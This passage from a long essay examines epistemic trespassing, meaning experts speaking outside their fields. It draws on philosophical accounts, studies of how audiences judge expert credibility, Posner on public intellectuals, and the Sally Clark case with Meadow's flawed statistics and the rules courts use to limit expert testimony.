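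DiPaolo's account doesn't identify a wrong specific to trespassing, because specialists can also abuse their authority inside their own field, as Didier Raoult arguably did with hydroxychloroquine. Some readers will also feel that the silent chemist is wrong to be so sure, which Ballantyne's account can explain but DiPaolo's can't. The two accounts are compatible, though, since Ballantyne's concerns what an expert should believe and DiPaolo's concerns what an expert owes to listeners. Laypeople may also be open to criticism. Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that they do something much like trespassing when they use general tests to decide which experts to trust.

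### Neighbours

Watson thinks that Ballantyne draws the boundaries between fields too sharply and is too quick to treat outsiders as trespassers. Many fields overlap, or one lies inside another, and people who work in one learn a good deal about the other.

Watson gives the example of a patient whose main doctor is a specialist in blood diseases. A cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the main doctor rejects the advice, knowing that the patient cannot absorb enough food to survive one. The main doctor has overruled a specialist on cancer treatment, but responsibly, because both doctors know about medicine in general and only the main doctor has considered the whole patient. Similarly, a family doctor who is not an immunologist can properly tell parents that a vaccine is safe, because the doctor can follow the research and knows whom to trust about it.

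An expert can speak with authority about another field only where it overlaps with their own. A hospital lawyer who helps to write the policy on brain death can explain the legal and medical criteria for it, but would be trespassing by recommending a dose of painkiller.

Watson also cites studies in which teams of different specialists made about 20% fewer medical errors. This is good evidence for teamwork, but weaker evidence that team members are usually right when they judge a colleague's subject, because a nurse can prevent an error just by asking a surgeon to look again.

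Ballantyne could accept most of these examples, because a field in his sense can be very narrow, and a doctor who knows enough to answer the question about this patient is not outside it. He and Watson still disagree about when to be suspicious. Ballantyne wants people who cross a boundary between fields to justify themselves, while Watson would take an interest in people from neighbouring fields and be suspicious only of those from distant ones. Watson's attitude seems safer in a hospital, because a pharmacist who has to prove their competence before querying a prescription may keep quiet.

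Pauling is a harder test for Watson's account, because he had done distinguished work close to medicine. In 1949 he and his colleagues traced sickle-cell anaemia to an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It was the first disease to be traced to a faulty protein. His knowledge overlapped with medicine on what molecules do in the body, but not on how to find out whether a treatment helps patients live longer. Watson's account therefore gives the right verdict if we assess the overlap separately for each question. Someone who only knew that Pauling had made a great discovery about a blood disease would probably have overestimated the overlap, and Pauling seems to have done the same.

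Watson's example of a trespasser is Andrew Wakefield, a specialist in gut diseases who in 1998 linked the MMR vaccine to autism. The example is imperfect because investigators later found that his research was fraudulent, and an immunologist who had invented the same results would have misled people at least as badly.

### Who decides where a field ends?

A more basic difficulty, which the economist Noah Smith raises in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, is that in practice the people already in a field decide who is trespassing on it. Ballantyne counts Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion. Smith points out that Dawkins has spent years writing about religion and has given up biology for it, and asks why the subject should belong to philosophers rather than clergy or sociologists. He adds that some scholars of religion regard the philosophers as the trespassers.

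A Canadian national task force publishes guidelines on breast cancer screening, mainly for family doctors and nurses. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* (2022) accuses the task force of trespassing, because kidney specialists chaired its breast-screening panels in 2011 and 2018 and neither panel included a breast surgeon, a radiologist, an oncologist or a patient. However, whether to screen healthy women is a hybridized question, one that no single field can answer. Radiologists know what a scan can detect, but they have no special authority on how many false alarms are worth one life saved, and some of them earn their living from screening. A panel of only radiologists could have faced the same accusation. The sensible complaint is that the panels lacked the relevant specialists, which would be a problem whatever the chair's field.

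Smith's worst case is what he calls "epistemic squatting", in which a group of people with no real expertise control a field by citing and promoting one another. His examples are string theorists in physics, who he says kept promising tests that never came, and the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics. According to Smith, freshwater economists built models that bore little resemblance to reality, won Nobel Prizes for them, and gave governments very bad advice after the financial crisis. Members of both groups would reject this description, and Smith takes a side in the economic dispute.

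Suppose Smith is right about the freshwater school. Ballantyne would allow an outsider to dismiss it only with good reason to think its methods unsound. Watson would expect good critics to come from nearby fields, and by Smith's account most of them did. The economist Paul Krugman criticised the freshwater models and the physicist Lee Smolin criticised string theory, each within his own discipline. For DiPaolo, a critic who sets out the reasons in public and claims no special authority commits no abuse. If anyone took advantage of novices, it was the economists whose standing exceeded their knowledge.

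All three accounts leave room for attacks on an unsound field, but none explains how a distant outsider could recognise one. This is a worry because Pauling, too, believed he was up against a closed and careless profession. His response to tests counts against him. The Mayo doctors ran a second trial to meet his objection about chemotherapy, and when the result went against him, he found another objection and accused them of fraud. A critic of an unsound field should be able to say in advance what result would change their mind.

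Smith also complains that Ballantyne counts the harms of trespassing but ignores the benefits. He describes a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make safety gear more comfortable. Each group had more novel ideas for the other groups' gear than for its own. Outsiders can also force insiders to improve, as when the baseball analyst Nate Silver took up election forecasting. And they are freer to break a consensus. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks when health authorities were advising against them, and the authorities later changed their advice.

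Novel ideas are not necessarily good, and these are successes chosen after the event, like the hits among papers with large pivots. Several of Smith's other examples also look more like collaboration than trespassing. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote his great work on economics with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. William Gosset, a brewer who made an important contribution to statistics, first spent a year with the statistician Karl Pearson. Tufekci is the best case for Smith, because she publicly and firmly disagreed with the specialists and turned out to be right. But she argued from published evidence that readers could look up, and the risk she asked them to take was small. A cloth mask is cheap and does little harm if it fails, whereas cancer patients who trust vitamin C and refuse chemotherapy may die.

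Smith and Ballantyne are partly answering different questions. A society can benefit from a few stubborn outsiders even if each is unreasonably sure of being right, because other people can test their ideas and discard most of them. Ballantyne asks what one of those outsiders ought to believe in the meantime.

### How climate scientists draw the line

Researchers who speak in public have to settle these matters themselves. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, report interviews with 47 people in climate science, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain. Most were natural scientists, and six worked mainly on communicating the science. The participants' views may not be typical, because the interviews took place in 2018, when scientists in both countries were marching in defence of science, and the researchers recruited some participants through others.

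The interviewees disagreed about whether scientists should campaign for climate policies. One of their worries, close to DiPaolo's, was about scientists who present themselves as authorities on subjects outside their expertise to audiences who can't tell where that expertise stops. Messling and colleagues call this "abuse of authority". One interviewee was troubled by people who "fluidly move across boundaries" without saying which side they are on, and thought this also makes scientists less credible on the subjects they do know.

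The interviewees found the boundary hard to locate. They said that a PhD distinguishes an expert from a well-read layperson, but not one area of expertise from another. Some thought that their training let them speak about neighbouring fields with more authority than a layperson and less than a specialist. Watson takes roughly the same position, but adds that scientists who depart from the consensus in a neighbouring field should say that their view is a minority one, and that those who don't may be abusing their position.

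Similar trouble arises when scientists move from science to policy. A climate scientist may know how much warming to expect from a given amount of carbon dioxide, but whether a government should tax carbon also depends on economics and on what people value. That makes it a hybridized question in Ballantyne's sense. Several interviewees described how easily a scientist can miss this. The scientist presents the findings to policymakers without recommending anything, sees no change in policy, concludes that the policymakers didn't understand, and explains again. But the policymakers may have understood the findings and weighed the drawbacks differently.

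Some interviewees had tried the disclaimer that they were speaking as citizens, but audiences still treated them as authorities. One pointed out that journalists interview a scientist because of the science, "not because you're a random citizen". If that experience is common, Gerken's guideline will protect listeners less than it seems to, although it would at least make the speaker's position honest.

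Keeping quiet also had risks. Many interviewees felt a duty to correct false claims about their own research, especially when few others could. One found that opponents took silence as support for the other side. Some thought it unethical to stay silent about a known danger, just as it would be for a doctor not to tell a patient about a cancer.

Many of the scientists feared the judgement of other scientists most. This fear may discourage some from speaking outside their field, but it also discourages people from speaking about what they know. Younger scientists in particular worried about their careers, and some planned not to speak out until they had made a reputation. If many do the same, the public will hear more from the scientists with the most impressive titles, who may no longer be the closest to the research.

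## How do audiences judge the expertise of public commentators?

If trespassing is an abuse of authority, as DiPaolo argues, it does most harm when listeners don't notice that the expert has left their field, or don't mind. In 2020 Scott Atlas, a radiologist who was advising the White House on COVID-19, told a press briefing, "You're supposed to believe the science, and I'm telling you the science." A group of infectious disease experts and former colleagues at Stanford publicly accused him of spreading falsehoods about masks and social distancing. *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) uses this dispute to introduce an experiment on scientific authority. To discount Atlas's advice because of his specialty, a viewer had to know what radiologists do and care that he was speaking outside his field, even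 if the advice was welcome.

### Matching experts to subjects

People seem to be good at telling which kind of expert a subject needs. Rainer Bromme and Eva Thomm of the University of Münster gave 98 undergraduates texts adapted from articles in *Nature* and *Science*, on topics such as climate change and X-rays. The students judged which experts from a list, including a biologist, an economist and a physicist, might have contributed to each text. Bromme and Thomm used a database of scientific publications to compare these judgements with the subjects of the journals each original article cited. According to WAMC's *We May Not Need An Electorate Of Scientists* (2016), an article by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, the students' judgements closely matched those subjects for every text, although most students said they knew very little about the topics.

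But the students only had to choose between whole disciplines, and might not have known that astrophysicists can be unreliable sources on gravitational-wave detectors. Lombrozo adds that in a public controversy each side usually has its own experts from a relevant discipline, so people can't decide whom to believe just by knowing which discipline is relevant. It is also easier to pick the right expert when a researcher asks than to defer to one in everyday life.

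In the first study of *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026), 208 American adults rated how relevant 18 attributes were to judging whether someone is an expert on abortion, homelessness, police brutality, nutrition, skincare or stock investments. Participants gave the highest ratings to general qualities such as intelligence, personal experience and moral character, followed by years of education, a relevant degree and recognition from peers. They did not consider an expert's politics very relevant. They rated some attributes as relevant to only one topic, such as wealth for stock investments and looks for skincare.

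People may not know what influences them, so the second study tested their reactions. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features independently to estimate the effect of each. The 498 participants each read six short biographies of invented experts, one per topic, and rated how expert, credible and trustworthy they seemed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.5 lifts an expert with an average rating above about 69% of the others.

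| Feature of the expert | Increase in trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Had researched the topic for a long time | 0.54 |
| Had a degree relevant to the topic | 0.53 |
| Had many citations and awards from peers | 0.41 |
| Had personal experience of the topic | 0.16 |
| Had studied at an Ivy League university | 0.11 |
| Had recognition from the public | 0.09 |

It is fairly encouraging that a relevant degree raised audiences' trust almost five times as much as a famous university did. There were exceptions, though. For an expert on investments, being a self-made multimillionaire raised trust as much as having a degree in finance instead of classics.

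The result for peer recognition is more worrying in cases like Linus Pauling's. If the effects simply add up, awards (0.41) would offset most of what an expert loses by having an irrelevant degree (0.53). Awards for work on the topic should count for something, but listeners may not check what an award was for, and Pauling's were not for research on cancer treatment.

Güngör and colleagues also found a "spillover", in which one good attribute improved people's impressions of the others. When an expert had a relevant degree, participants also thought that the expert had studied the topic for longer, had attended a more prestigious university and was better known to the public, whatever the biography said about these. Some of these inferences are reasonable, since people who publish a lot often do become better known. The spillover also resembles the *halo effect*, in which people form an overall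 impression of someone and then judge particular qualities to fit it. A halo would help a credentialed outsider, because listeners who are impressed by a physicist in general might overestimate how much the physicist has read about vaccines.

### When the speaker takes sides

The biographies in the second study did not mention the experts' opinions, but people usually come across commentators because those commentators have opinions. In the third study, 1,776 Americans, recruited in similar numbers from each side of the abortion debate, read a biography of the writer of a best-selling book on abortion. In one version, the writer had a degree in medicine, had published on the subject since graduating and had written two earlier books. In the other, the writer had a degree in mechanical engineering, had worked for ten years at a consulting company and had started researching abortion only three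 years before the best-seller. The biography also described the writer as pro-choice or pro-life, or did not mention the writer's views.

| Author of the book | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Engineer who shared the participant's view | 5.05 |
| Medical researcher whose views were unknown | 4.92 |
| Medical researcher who held the opposite view | 4.01 |
| Engineer whose views were unknown | 3.98 |

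Participants trusted an engineer who agreed with them more than a medical researcher who didn't, by about one point. Whether the author shared their views accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust, more than twice as much as the author's expertise (about 7.5%).

When participants didn't know the author's views, they trusted the medical researcher 0.94 points more than the engineer on average. Learning that the engineer agreed with them raised their trust in the engineer by 1.07 points, and learning that the medical researcher disagreed lowered their trust in the researcher by 0.91. Either change alone could close all or nearly all of the gap between the two.

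When participants knew the author's views, they still trusted the medical researcher more than an engineer with the same opinion. Pro-choice and pro-life participants were about equally biased, and about equally good at recognising the better-qualified author. People with stronger moral convictions about abortion reacted more strongly to the author's views.

Some of this preference for like-minded experts is reasonable. Someone who is 90% sure of a view must think that an expert who rejects it is probably wrong, and so has reason to trust that expert less than one who accepts it. Abortion is also partly a moral question, on which a medical degree gives no special authority.

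Listeners also want more from experts than knowledge. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) asked 237 people to rate a scientist who had written a blog post, using word pairs such as "competent" and "incompetent". The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers called expertise, integrity and benevolence. A degree is mainly evidence of expertise, but listeners may treat shared values as a sign of integrity and benevolence. In Güngör and colleagues' study, the author's views outweighed expertise most when participants rated trustworthiness.

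However, none of this explains why participants in the third study who agreed with an author also thought that the author had a more relevant academic background and had spent longer on the topic. Sharing a reader's opinion on abortion doesn't make an engineer's degree more relevant to it. Güngör and colleagues suspect that people first decide whom they like and then find qualifications to justify their choice. Agreement affected these impressions much less than it affected trust, so most participants were probably not badly mistaken about what the author had studied.

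The third study also combined the degree with years of experience, so it can't show how much the degree alone mattered. As Güngör and colleagues point out, the engineer was an extreme case, and people might regard a chemist's field as close enough to medicine. That would make real experts speaking outside their field harder to spot than the one in the experiment. But few topics divide Americans as much as abortion does, and expertise may count for more than politics on less divisive topics.

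### An outsider who disputes a specialist's claim

News reports often quote a scientist who has made a discovery and then a second scientist who doubts it. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, studied what happens when the doubter comes from another field. They wrote 16 short news articles based on real papers about politically neutral subjects. One was about the northern black swift, a bird that flies higher on moonlit nights. In each article, a critic called the findings "debatable". The critic had the same academic title whether or not they worked in the relevant field. In one article, the critic was either an evolutionary ecologist or a microbiologist.

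In the third of three experiments, 105 Australians rated their trust in a scientist at 6.55 out of 10 when the scientist's critic was a specialist and 7.05 when the critic was an outsider. The difference was small (0.27 standard deviations). It was about the same in an experiment with an international online sample (0.26) and somewhat larger among psychology students (0.39). In all three experiments, only participants with better scientific knowledge or reasoning took the critic's field into account when rating the scientist.

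The Australians also rated the critics, and they rated specialists much higher than outsiders (5.52 versus 3.39). Most participants had evidently noticed that the outsider was commenting on an unfamiliar subject and rated the outsider lower for it, but this did much less to restore their trust in the scientist being criticized. Participants also trusted a critic less if the critic had a vested interest, such as working for a maker of weight-loss pills, but the Australians did not trust the original scientist any more as a result.

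The experiments can't show whether an outsider's criticism does nearly as much damage as a specialist's, because every article included a critic. If readers would have given the scientist 7.1 without any criticism, the outsider did almost no damage. If they would have given 8.5, the outsider did about three-quarters as much damage as the specialist. Testing a version of the articles without a critic would settle the question.

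### Nonsense from a physicist

The claims in these experiments were meaningful, so a well-informed reader could have assessed them. Hoogeveen and colleagues instead tested how a source's authority affects people's judgments of meaningless statements. They used a website that strings together New Age buzzwords to generate two three-sentence passages, and showed both to 10,195 people in 24 countries. They attributed one passage to "a spiritual authority in world religions" and the other to "a scientific authority in the field of particle physics", and varied which passage went with which authority across participants.

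On average, people rated the physicist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible than the guru's on a seven-point scale. The physicist's statement scored higher in every country, and even among very religious people, although the gap was smaller for them. About 76% of participants rated the physicist's statement at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55% for the guru's.

The physicist's credential was no evidence for the statement, since no field's methods could establish a meaningless sentence. But this doesn't show that three-quarters of people believe whatever a physicist tells them. The most common answer was the midpoint, which many may have chosen to mean "I don't know". Participants also had nothing to gain by being careful, and much of real physics sounds just as strange to a layperson.

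The comparison was with a guru, so the result could reflect distrust of gurus more than trust in physicists. A version with no named source would have helped to separate these explanations, and Hoogeveen and colleagues mention another study in which adding a famous name, such as Aristotle's, made nonsense seem more profound. The physicist also appeared in an old-fashioned suit in front of a chalkboard of equations, while the guru wore robes against a purple galaxy, so the job title may not explain the whole effect.

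### Who gets an audience?

Researchers chose the speakers in these experiments, but journalists and producers usually choose the ones the public hears. Tetlock suspects that they prefer overconfident experts. Richard Posner was an American appeals court judge who also taught law at the University of Chicago. In *Public Intellectuals* (2002), a talk about his 2001 book of the same name, he says that credentials play a large part in the choice.

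Posner defines a public intellectual as someone who uses general ideas to comment on current events in the popular media. Most used to be independent writers, but many are now professors. When a crisis breaks, most journalists don't know the subject, so they look for articulate academics whose credentials will impress an audience. Academic specialties have become so narrow that the news falls within a particular professor's field only by accident. Posner recalls that when a historian submitted a book on the 1958 World's Fair in Brussels, the university press sent it to specialists in the history of world's fairs. He thinks such a historian is unlikely to have anything useful to say about Al-Qaeda, but clever people tend to be self-confident and will answer if asked.

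One of Posner's examples is a petition in which 400 historians claimed, during President Clinton's impeachment, that the history of the Constitution clearly gave no basis for impeaching him. Posner replies that this history is murky and that most of the 400 did not specialise in constitutional history. Readers might have taken the petition for 400 separate expert judgements, but most signatories may have been relying on a few colleagues.

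*Posner Proves Case* (2002), a hostile review of Posner's book in The American Prospect by the journalism professor Carol Polsgrove, explains his economic theory that opinions are "credence goods", whose quality buyers can't determine before they buy. Readers therefore go by a writer's rhetoric, commitment and credentials. Readers of a newspaper column usually can't catch mistakes the way reviewers and expert readers do in academic work, and a professor who embarrasses himself in public can return to full-time teaching.

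Posner's evidence includes a long list of failed predictions. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected food and water rationing in the United States by 1974. The economist Lester Thurow argued in the 1980s that the twenty-first century would belong to Japan. In the 1990s he said it would belong to the United States, without acknowledging his mistake, and his books continued to sell. According to Posner, "there is nobody except me keeping track".

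Some critics objected that Posner was himself judging economists and military historians without knowing their fields. He replied that nobody needs to know biology to see that a predicted famine didn't happen. That is a good defence of his chapters on predictions, but a weaker one of his chapters on literary critics and philosophers, where there is no event to check. He also chose the failures himself, so they can't show how often public intellectuals are wrong. Tetlock's study is much better evidence on that because it scored every forecast.

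Posner listed 546 public intellectuals and counted how often the media mentioned each of them between 1995 and 2000, and how often scholars cited them. Among the 100 with the most media mentions, those with more mentions tended to have fewer scholarly citations. Posner concluded that publicity comes at the expense of scholarship. But the online magazine Slate pointed out that across all 546, people with more media mentions tended to have more scholarly citations. Eighteen people were in the top 100 for both mentions and citations.

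The difference may come from former officials. Times Higher Education's *Join in the fight while leaning on lamppost* notes that Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, headed the media list, while Posner himself was 70th. Slate observed in another article that the people with the most mentions had often worked in government. Journalists may want to hear from them because of the power they once held. If so, a professorship is not the main route to the very top of the list.

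These figures depend on the quality of the list, which reviewers widely criticized. Polsgrove complained that Posner had started with another author's 1970 list and apparently added names as they occurred to him, including the novelist Toni Morrison but not Alice Walker. A mostly respectful review from the Hoover Institution, a think tank, found no good evidence for the decline claimed in the book's subtitle. Readers have forgotten the weak writers of the past but not yet those of the present.

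The Hoover reviewer also doubted that readers are as helpless as Posner thinks. The few, well-educated people who follow public intellectuals learn whom to trust and know what to expect from different magazines. A small number of knowledgeable readers is often enough to maintain quality in a market. Think-tank scholars who want to influence policy lose credibility if their work is poor. The reviewer added that little public commentary comes from academics writing carelessly outside their field.

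Güngör and colleagues' first two studies support the reviewer, because ordinary Americans gave most weight to sensible signs of expertise, but their third study supports Posner. The reviewer's example of good judgement was trusting the political scientist James Q. Wilson and distrusting the linguist Noam Chomsky on public affairs. A well-informed reader might do that, but so might any conservative, because Wilson was a conservative and Chomsky is far to the left.

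Posner thought the harm was small because hardly anyone acts on what public intellectuals say. He believed they mainly entertain people and reassure each political camp that somebody articulate and credentialed agrees with it. Güngör and colleagues describe a similar demand for "congenial expertise", but are more worried about it. If an audience wants a credentialed ally and no specialist will defend its position, someone with a credential in another subject can do so. The audience may then prefer a trespasser who tells them what they want to hear to a specialist who doesn't.

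Posner suggested that professors post all their public commentary online, along with what they earned from it. An audience member objected that anyone could already find such things on the internet. Posner answered that sorting through thousands of search results takes time, and that few people have a reason to do it.

### "Come back when you have a PhD"

People can also use a missing credential as an excuse to reject someone. In his 2008 blog post *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this happening to him. He wrote about human rationality and about what he calls "strange, exotic-sounding ideas", such as superintelligence. When people rejected the strange ideas, they often cited his lack of a PhD, and some advised him to get one.

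Yudkowsky thinks his lack of a degree was rarely what first made people reject his idea. In his view, they dismissed it at once because it reminded them of science fiction or a doomsday cult, then looked for a justification when somebody asked why, and found the missing degree. As evidence, he points out that nobody raised the same objection to his writing on rationality. He predicts that if he got a doctorate, the same people would tell him to come back with tenure at a major university.

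Yudkowsky's example is Eric Drexler, who proposed building machines out of individual molecules. Critics asked him for technical details or told him to get a PhD. He spent six years working out the details and earned a doctorate for it, but as far as Yudkowsky had heard, none of the critics changed their minds. This is an anecdote about unnamed critics, some of whom may have read the details and found them unconvincing.

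Güngör and colleagues' third study partly supports Yudkowsky. Participants found an author's background less relevant when they disagreed with the author, much as Yudkowsky's critics seem to have noticed his lack of a degree only when they disliked his conclusion. But the study also suggests that he underestimates credentials. He guesses that when a claim sounds wrong to a novice, it takes roughly a Nobel Prize to outweigh that first impression. In the study, better qualifications raised trust by about as much for an author with unwelcome views as for any other, although readers still trusted that author less than a less qualified one who agreed with them.

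Yudkowsky makes an exception for "magical-sounding technobabble", which doesn't sound wrong to a novice because it doesn't sound like anything in particular. What Hoogeveen and colleagues' physicist says fits this exception well. A credential may therefore help a speaker most when listeners have no opinion about the claim, which is also when they are least able to notice nonsense.

The first reply to Yudkowsky's post objected that people may have more than one real reason for rejecting an idea. The commenter argued that whether an author has a PhD and what people with PhDs think of the author's claims can both matter, along with how strange the idea is. The commenter also advised Yudkowsky to worry less about average listeners, who are very hard to convince of an unusual idea, and more about experts who could build on his work.

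## How do courts decide what a specialist may testify about?

Ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw and heard, but expert witnesses may also give opinions. Courts therefore need a rule for which opinions a particular expert is qualified to give. The judge who decides this is usually a layperson on the subject.

### The trial of Sally Clark

Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose first son, Christopher, died in December 1996 at 11 weeks old. Her second son, Harry, died in January 1998 at 8 weeks. In November 1999 a jury convicted her, by 10 to 2, of murdering both. According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), the case depended on medical evidence, and the doctors disagreed about it. Even some of the prosecution's experts would not say that Harry had been killed.

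The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified for the prosecution that neither death was natural. He also gave the jury a statistic about sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or "cot death"), the sudden, unexplained death of a baby. The statistic came from a large government-funded study for which he was writing the preface. The study considered three risk factors: the mother's age, a smoker in the household and the lack of a wage earner. In families like the Clarks, who had none of these, the estimated risk of a SIDS death was 1 in 8,543.

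When the prosecution asked about two such deaths, Meadow multiplied the 1 in 8,543 figure by itself to get a chance of about 1 in 73 million. At 700,000 births a year, that would mean one such family in a century. He compared it to backing an 80 to 1 outsider in the Grand National horse race and winning four years running.

### Why squaring was wrong

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given that the first has happened*. Meadow could multiply 1 in 8,543 by itself only if a family that had lost one baby to SIDS was no more likely than before to lose another. The results of horse races in different years are roughly independent in this way, but brothers share parents and a home. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) pointed out that unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much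 more likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that families who have already had one death face a 1 in 100 risk of a second. The chance of two deaths is then 1 in 854,300, about 85 times higher than Meadow's figure. Any increase in risk after a first death would make his figure too small.

The study's report gave the figure of 1 in 73 million but warned that the calculation left out other factors that might run in families. It also said that after a second death, doctors should look for an inherited disorder as well as investigate the circumstances. The jury saw a table from the report without these warnings, and Meadow didn't mention them. But one of the report's editors, testifying for the defence, told the jury that squaring the risk of one death to get the figure was an oversimplification.

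### Why a correct figure would not have settled the case

Some newspapers reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that Clark was innocent. That would have been wrong even if the figure had been right, a mistake known as the *prosecutor's fallacy*. Two SIDS deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders, and the jury already knew that something rare had happened. The Royal Statistical Society explained that what mattered was how likely the deaths were under each explanation.

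If double SIDS and double murder are the only two possibilities, and their rates are *s* and *m*, the chance that two deaths were SIDS is *s*/(*s* + *m*). The table applies Meadow's figure to 730 million hypothetical families with two babies, so 10 of them lose both babies to SIDS. The murder rates are made up.

| Rate of double murder | Families with two SIDS deaths | Families with two murders | Chance that two deaths were SIDS |
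|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 million | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 1 in 73 million | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 7.3 million | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Meadow's figure of 1 in 73 million does not include how often parents murder two of their children, and depending on that rate, it is compatible with either probable innocence or probable guilt. The rate cannot be calculated by squaring the risk of a single murder, because a parent who has killed one child may be more likely to kill another. Medical evidence about the particular babies would then raise or lower the odds of guilt.

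The calculation also leaves out other explanations, such as an undiagnosed infection, and the possibility that the two babies died of different causes. The jury had to reach a separate verdict on each death. The Court of Appeal noted that if either death was not SIDS, the 1 in 73 million figure was irrelevant to the other.

### Two appeals

Clark's lawyers did not object to the statistic at her trial. The judge told the jury that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics", but he did not tell them to ignore the statistic.

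Her first appeal failed in October 2000. The judges accepted that the figure did not help decide whether the deaths were natural, but they thought the rest of the case against her was overwhelming. They also rejected a complaint that Meadow had gone beyond his expertise, because he had based his conclusions on the medical evidence and the circumstances of the deaths. This reasoning is weak because, even if Meadow reached his own conclusion as a paediatrician should, he still gave the jury a calculation that needed a statistician.

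The Royal Statistical Society issued its statement a year later, urging courts to accept statistical evidence only from qualified statisticians. Its president, Green (2002), repeated the request in a letter the following January. Ray Hill, a mathematician at Salford University, was among those who took up Clark's case, and he wrote a paper called "Why Sally Clark is, probably, innocent". *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million* (James, 2002) reports that Hill had made his name in a different branch of mathematics. So he was himself an outsider to medicine, and to some extent to statistics, when he helped expose another outsider's mistake.

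The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003, mainly for a different reason. Alan Williams, the pathologist who had examined both bodies, had not disclosed laboratory results showing bacteria in the fluid around Harry's brain and spine, which is normally sterile. An expert for the defence thought an infection had probably killed Harry. The prosecution's expert disagreed, and the judges found both equally impressive. Since a jury might have believed the defence's expert, the convictions were unsafe.

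The judges did not hear full argument about the statistic, but said it would probably have been enough on its own to overturn the convictions. They suspected that the comparison with horse racing had strongly influenced the jury. They decided the appeal, however, on a pathologist's mishandling of his own laboratory results, which a rule keeping every expert within their field would not have prevented.

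### The disciplinary cases

Clark's father complained about Meadow to the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors. In July 2005 a GMC panel found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct and struck him off the medical register. The High Court overturned both decisions in February 2006, and the GMC appealed. In *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006), the Court of Appeal ruled unanimously that expert witnesses are not immune from professional discipline over their evidence, according to Family Law, a legal publisher. But two of the three judges agreed with the High Court that Meadow had not committed serious professional misconduct, and regarded his mistakes as honest.

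One issue in *General Medical Council v Meadow with HM Attorney General* (2007), according to the summary in Medical Law Reports, was whether it was misconduct to give mistaken evidence and not point out a lack of expertise. Meadow had told the GMC, "I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statistician". CAUSEweb's *I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statisitcian* considers this partly true, because the figure was in the report. But he had also defended the figure under cross-examination and illustrated it with a horse-racing comparison. Jurors could reasonably have assumed that an eminent paediatrician had checked the calculation.

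A different panel found Williams guilty of serious professional misconduct, but not of bad faith. It barred him from working on Home Office and coroners' cases for three years. According to the High Court's judgment in *Williams v General Medical Council* (2007), he undertook to keep to this restriction while he appealed.

### The American rule

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. It lets a witness qualify through "knowledge, skill, experience, training or education", so a degree is not essential. The official notes in the US Code (2023) give the example of landowners testifying about land values. The Cumbrian sheep farmers could presumably have qualified as experts on grazing sheep in the hills.

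Being qualified is not enough. Under the current text, which the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces reproduces, the side that calls the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
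- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

All four conditions are about the testimony the expert is offering in this case, and a degree does not establish any of them.

The emphasis on reliability comes from the US Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused their children's birth defects. Their eight experts had impressive credentials, but the lower courts rejected the experts' evidence because scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was not the only test. The trial judge must make sure that scientific testimony is "not only relevant, but reliable", and can ask, for example, whether anyone has tested the theory and how often the method gives wrong answers. The families still lost, because an appeals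 court applied the new standard in 1995 and excluded their experts again.

Sound expertise can also be irrelevant to the question. In its opinion, the Supreme Court gives the example of an expert on the phases of the moon, who could help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark. That knowledge would not help the jury decide whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless there was good evidence that the moon can cause irrational behavior.

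Judges can apply the same reasoning to neighbouring subjects. In *Wheeling Pittsburgh Steel v. Beelman River Terminals* (2001), a dispute over steel damaged in a flood, a federal appeals court accepted that a hydrologist was an expert on flood risk but ruled that the trial judge should not have let him give opinions on safe warehousing, in which he had no training or experience.

The latest amendment to Rule 702 took effect in December 2023. *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023* (2023), by the law firm Carlton Fields, describes its two changes. The rule now states that the side calling the expert must show that the rule's conditions are more likely than not to be met. It also requires the opinion itself to reflect a reliable application of the method, so an expert who uses a sound method can't draw a stronger conclusion than the method supports. The standard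 of proof was not new, but according to a drafting committee explanation reproduced by Open Casebook, people had to look for it in earlier cases, and *Daubert* mentioned it only in a footnote. The amended rule has applied in US military courts since May 2025.

### The English duty to speak up

Courts in England and Wales also assess whether expert opinion is reliable, but their rules place more responsibility on the expert. Rule 19.2 of the Criminal Procedure Rules requires experts to define their area of expertise, both in their report and when they testify. If a lawyer asks them something outside it, they must tell the court. Their duty to the court overrides any obligation to the side paying them.

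The Criminal Procedure Rules did not exist when Meadow testified, although a judge in a 1993 shipping case had described the same duty. The duty might not have stopped him, because experts can declare the limits of their expertise only if they recognise them. If Meadow thought he was only quoting a report, he may not have noticed that multiplying the two risks raised a question outside paediatrics.

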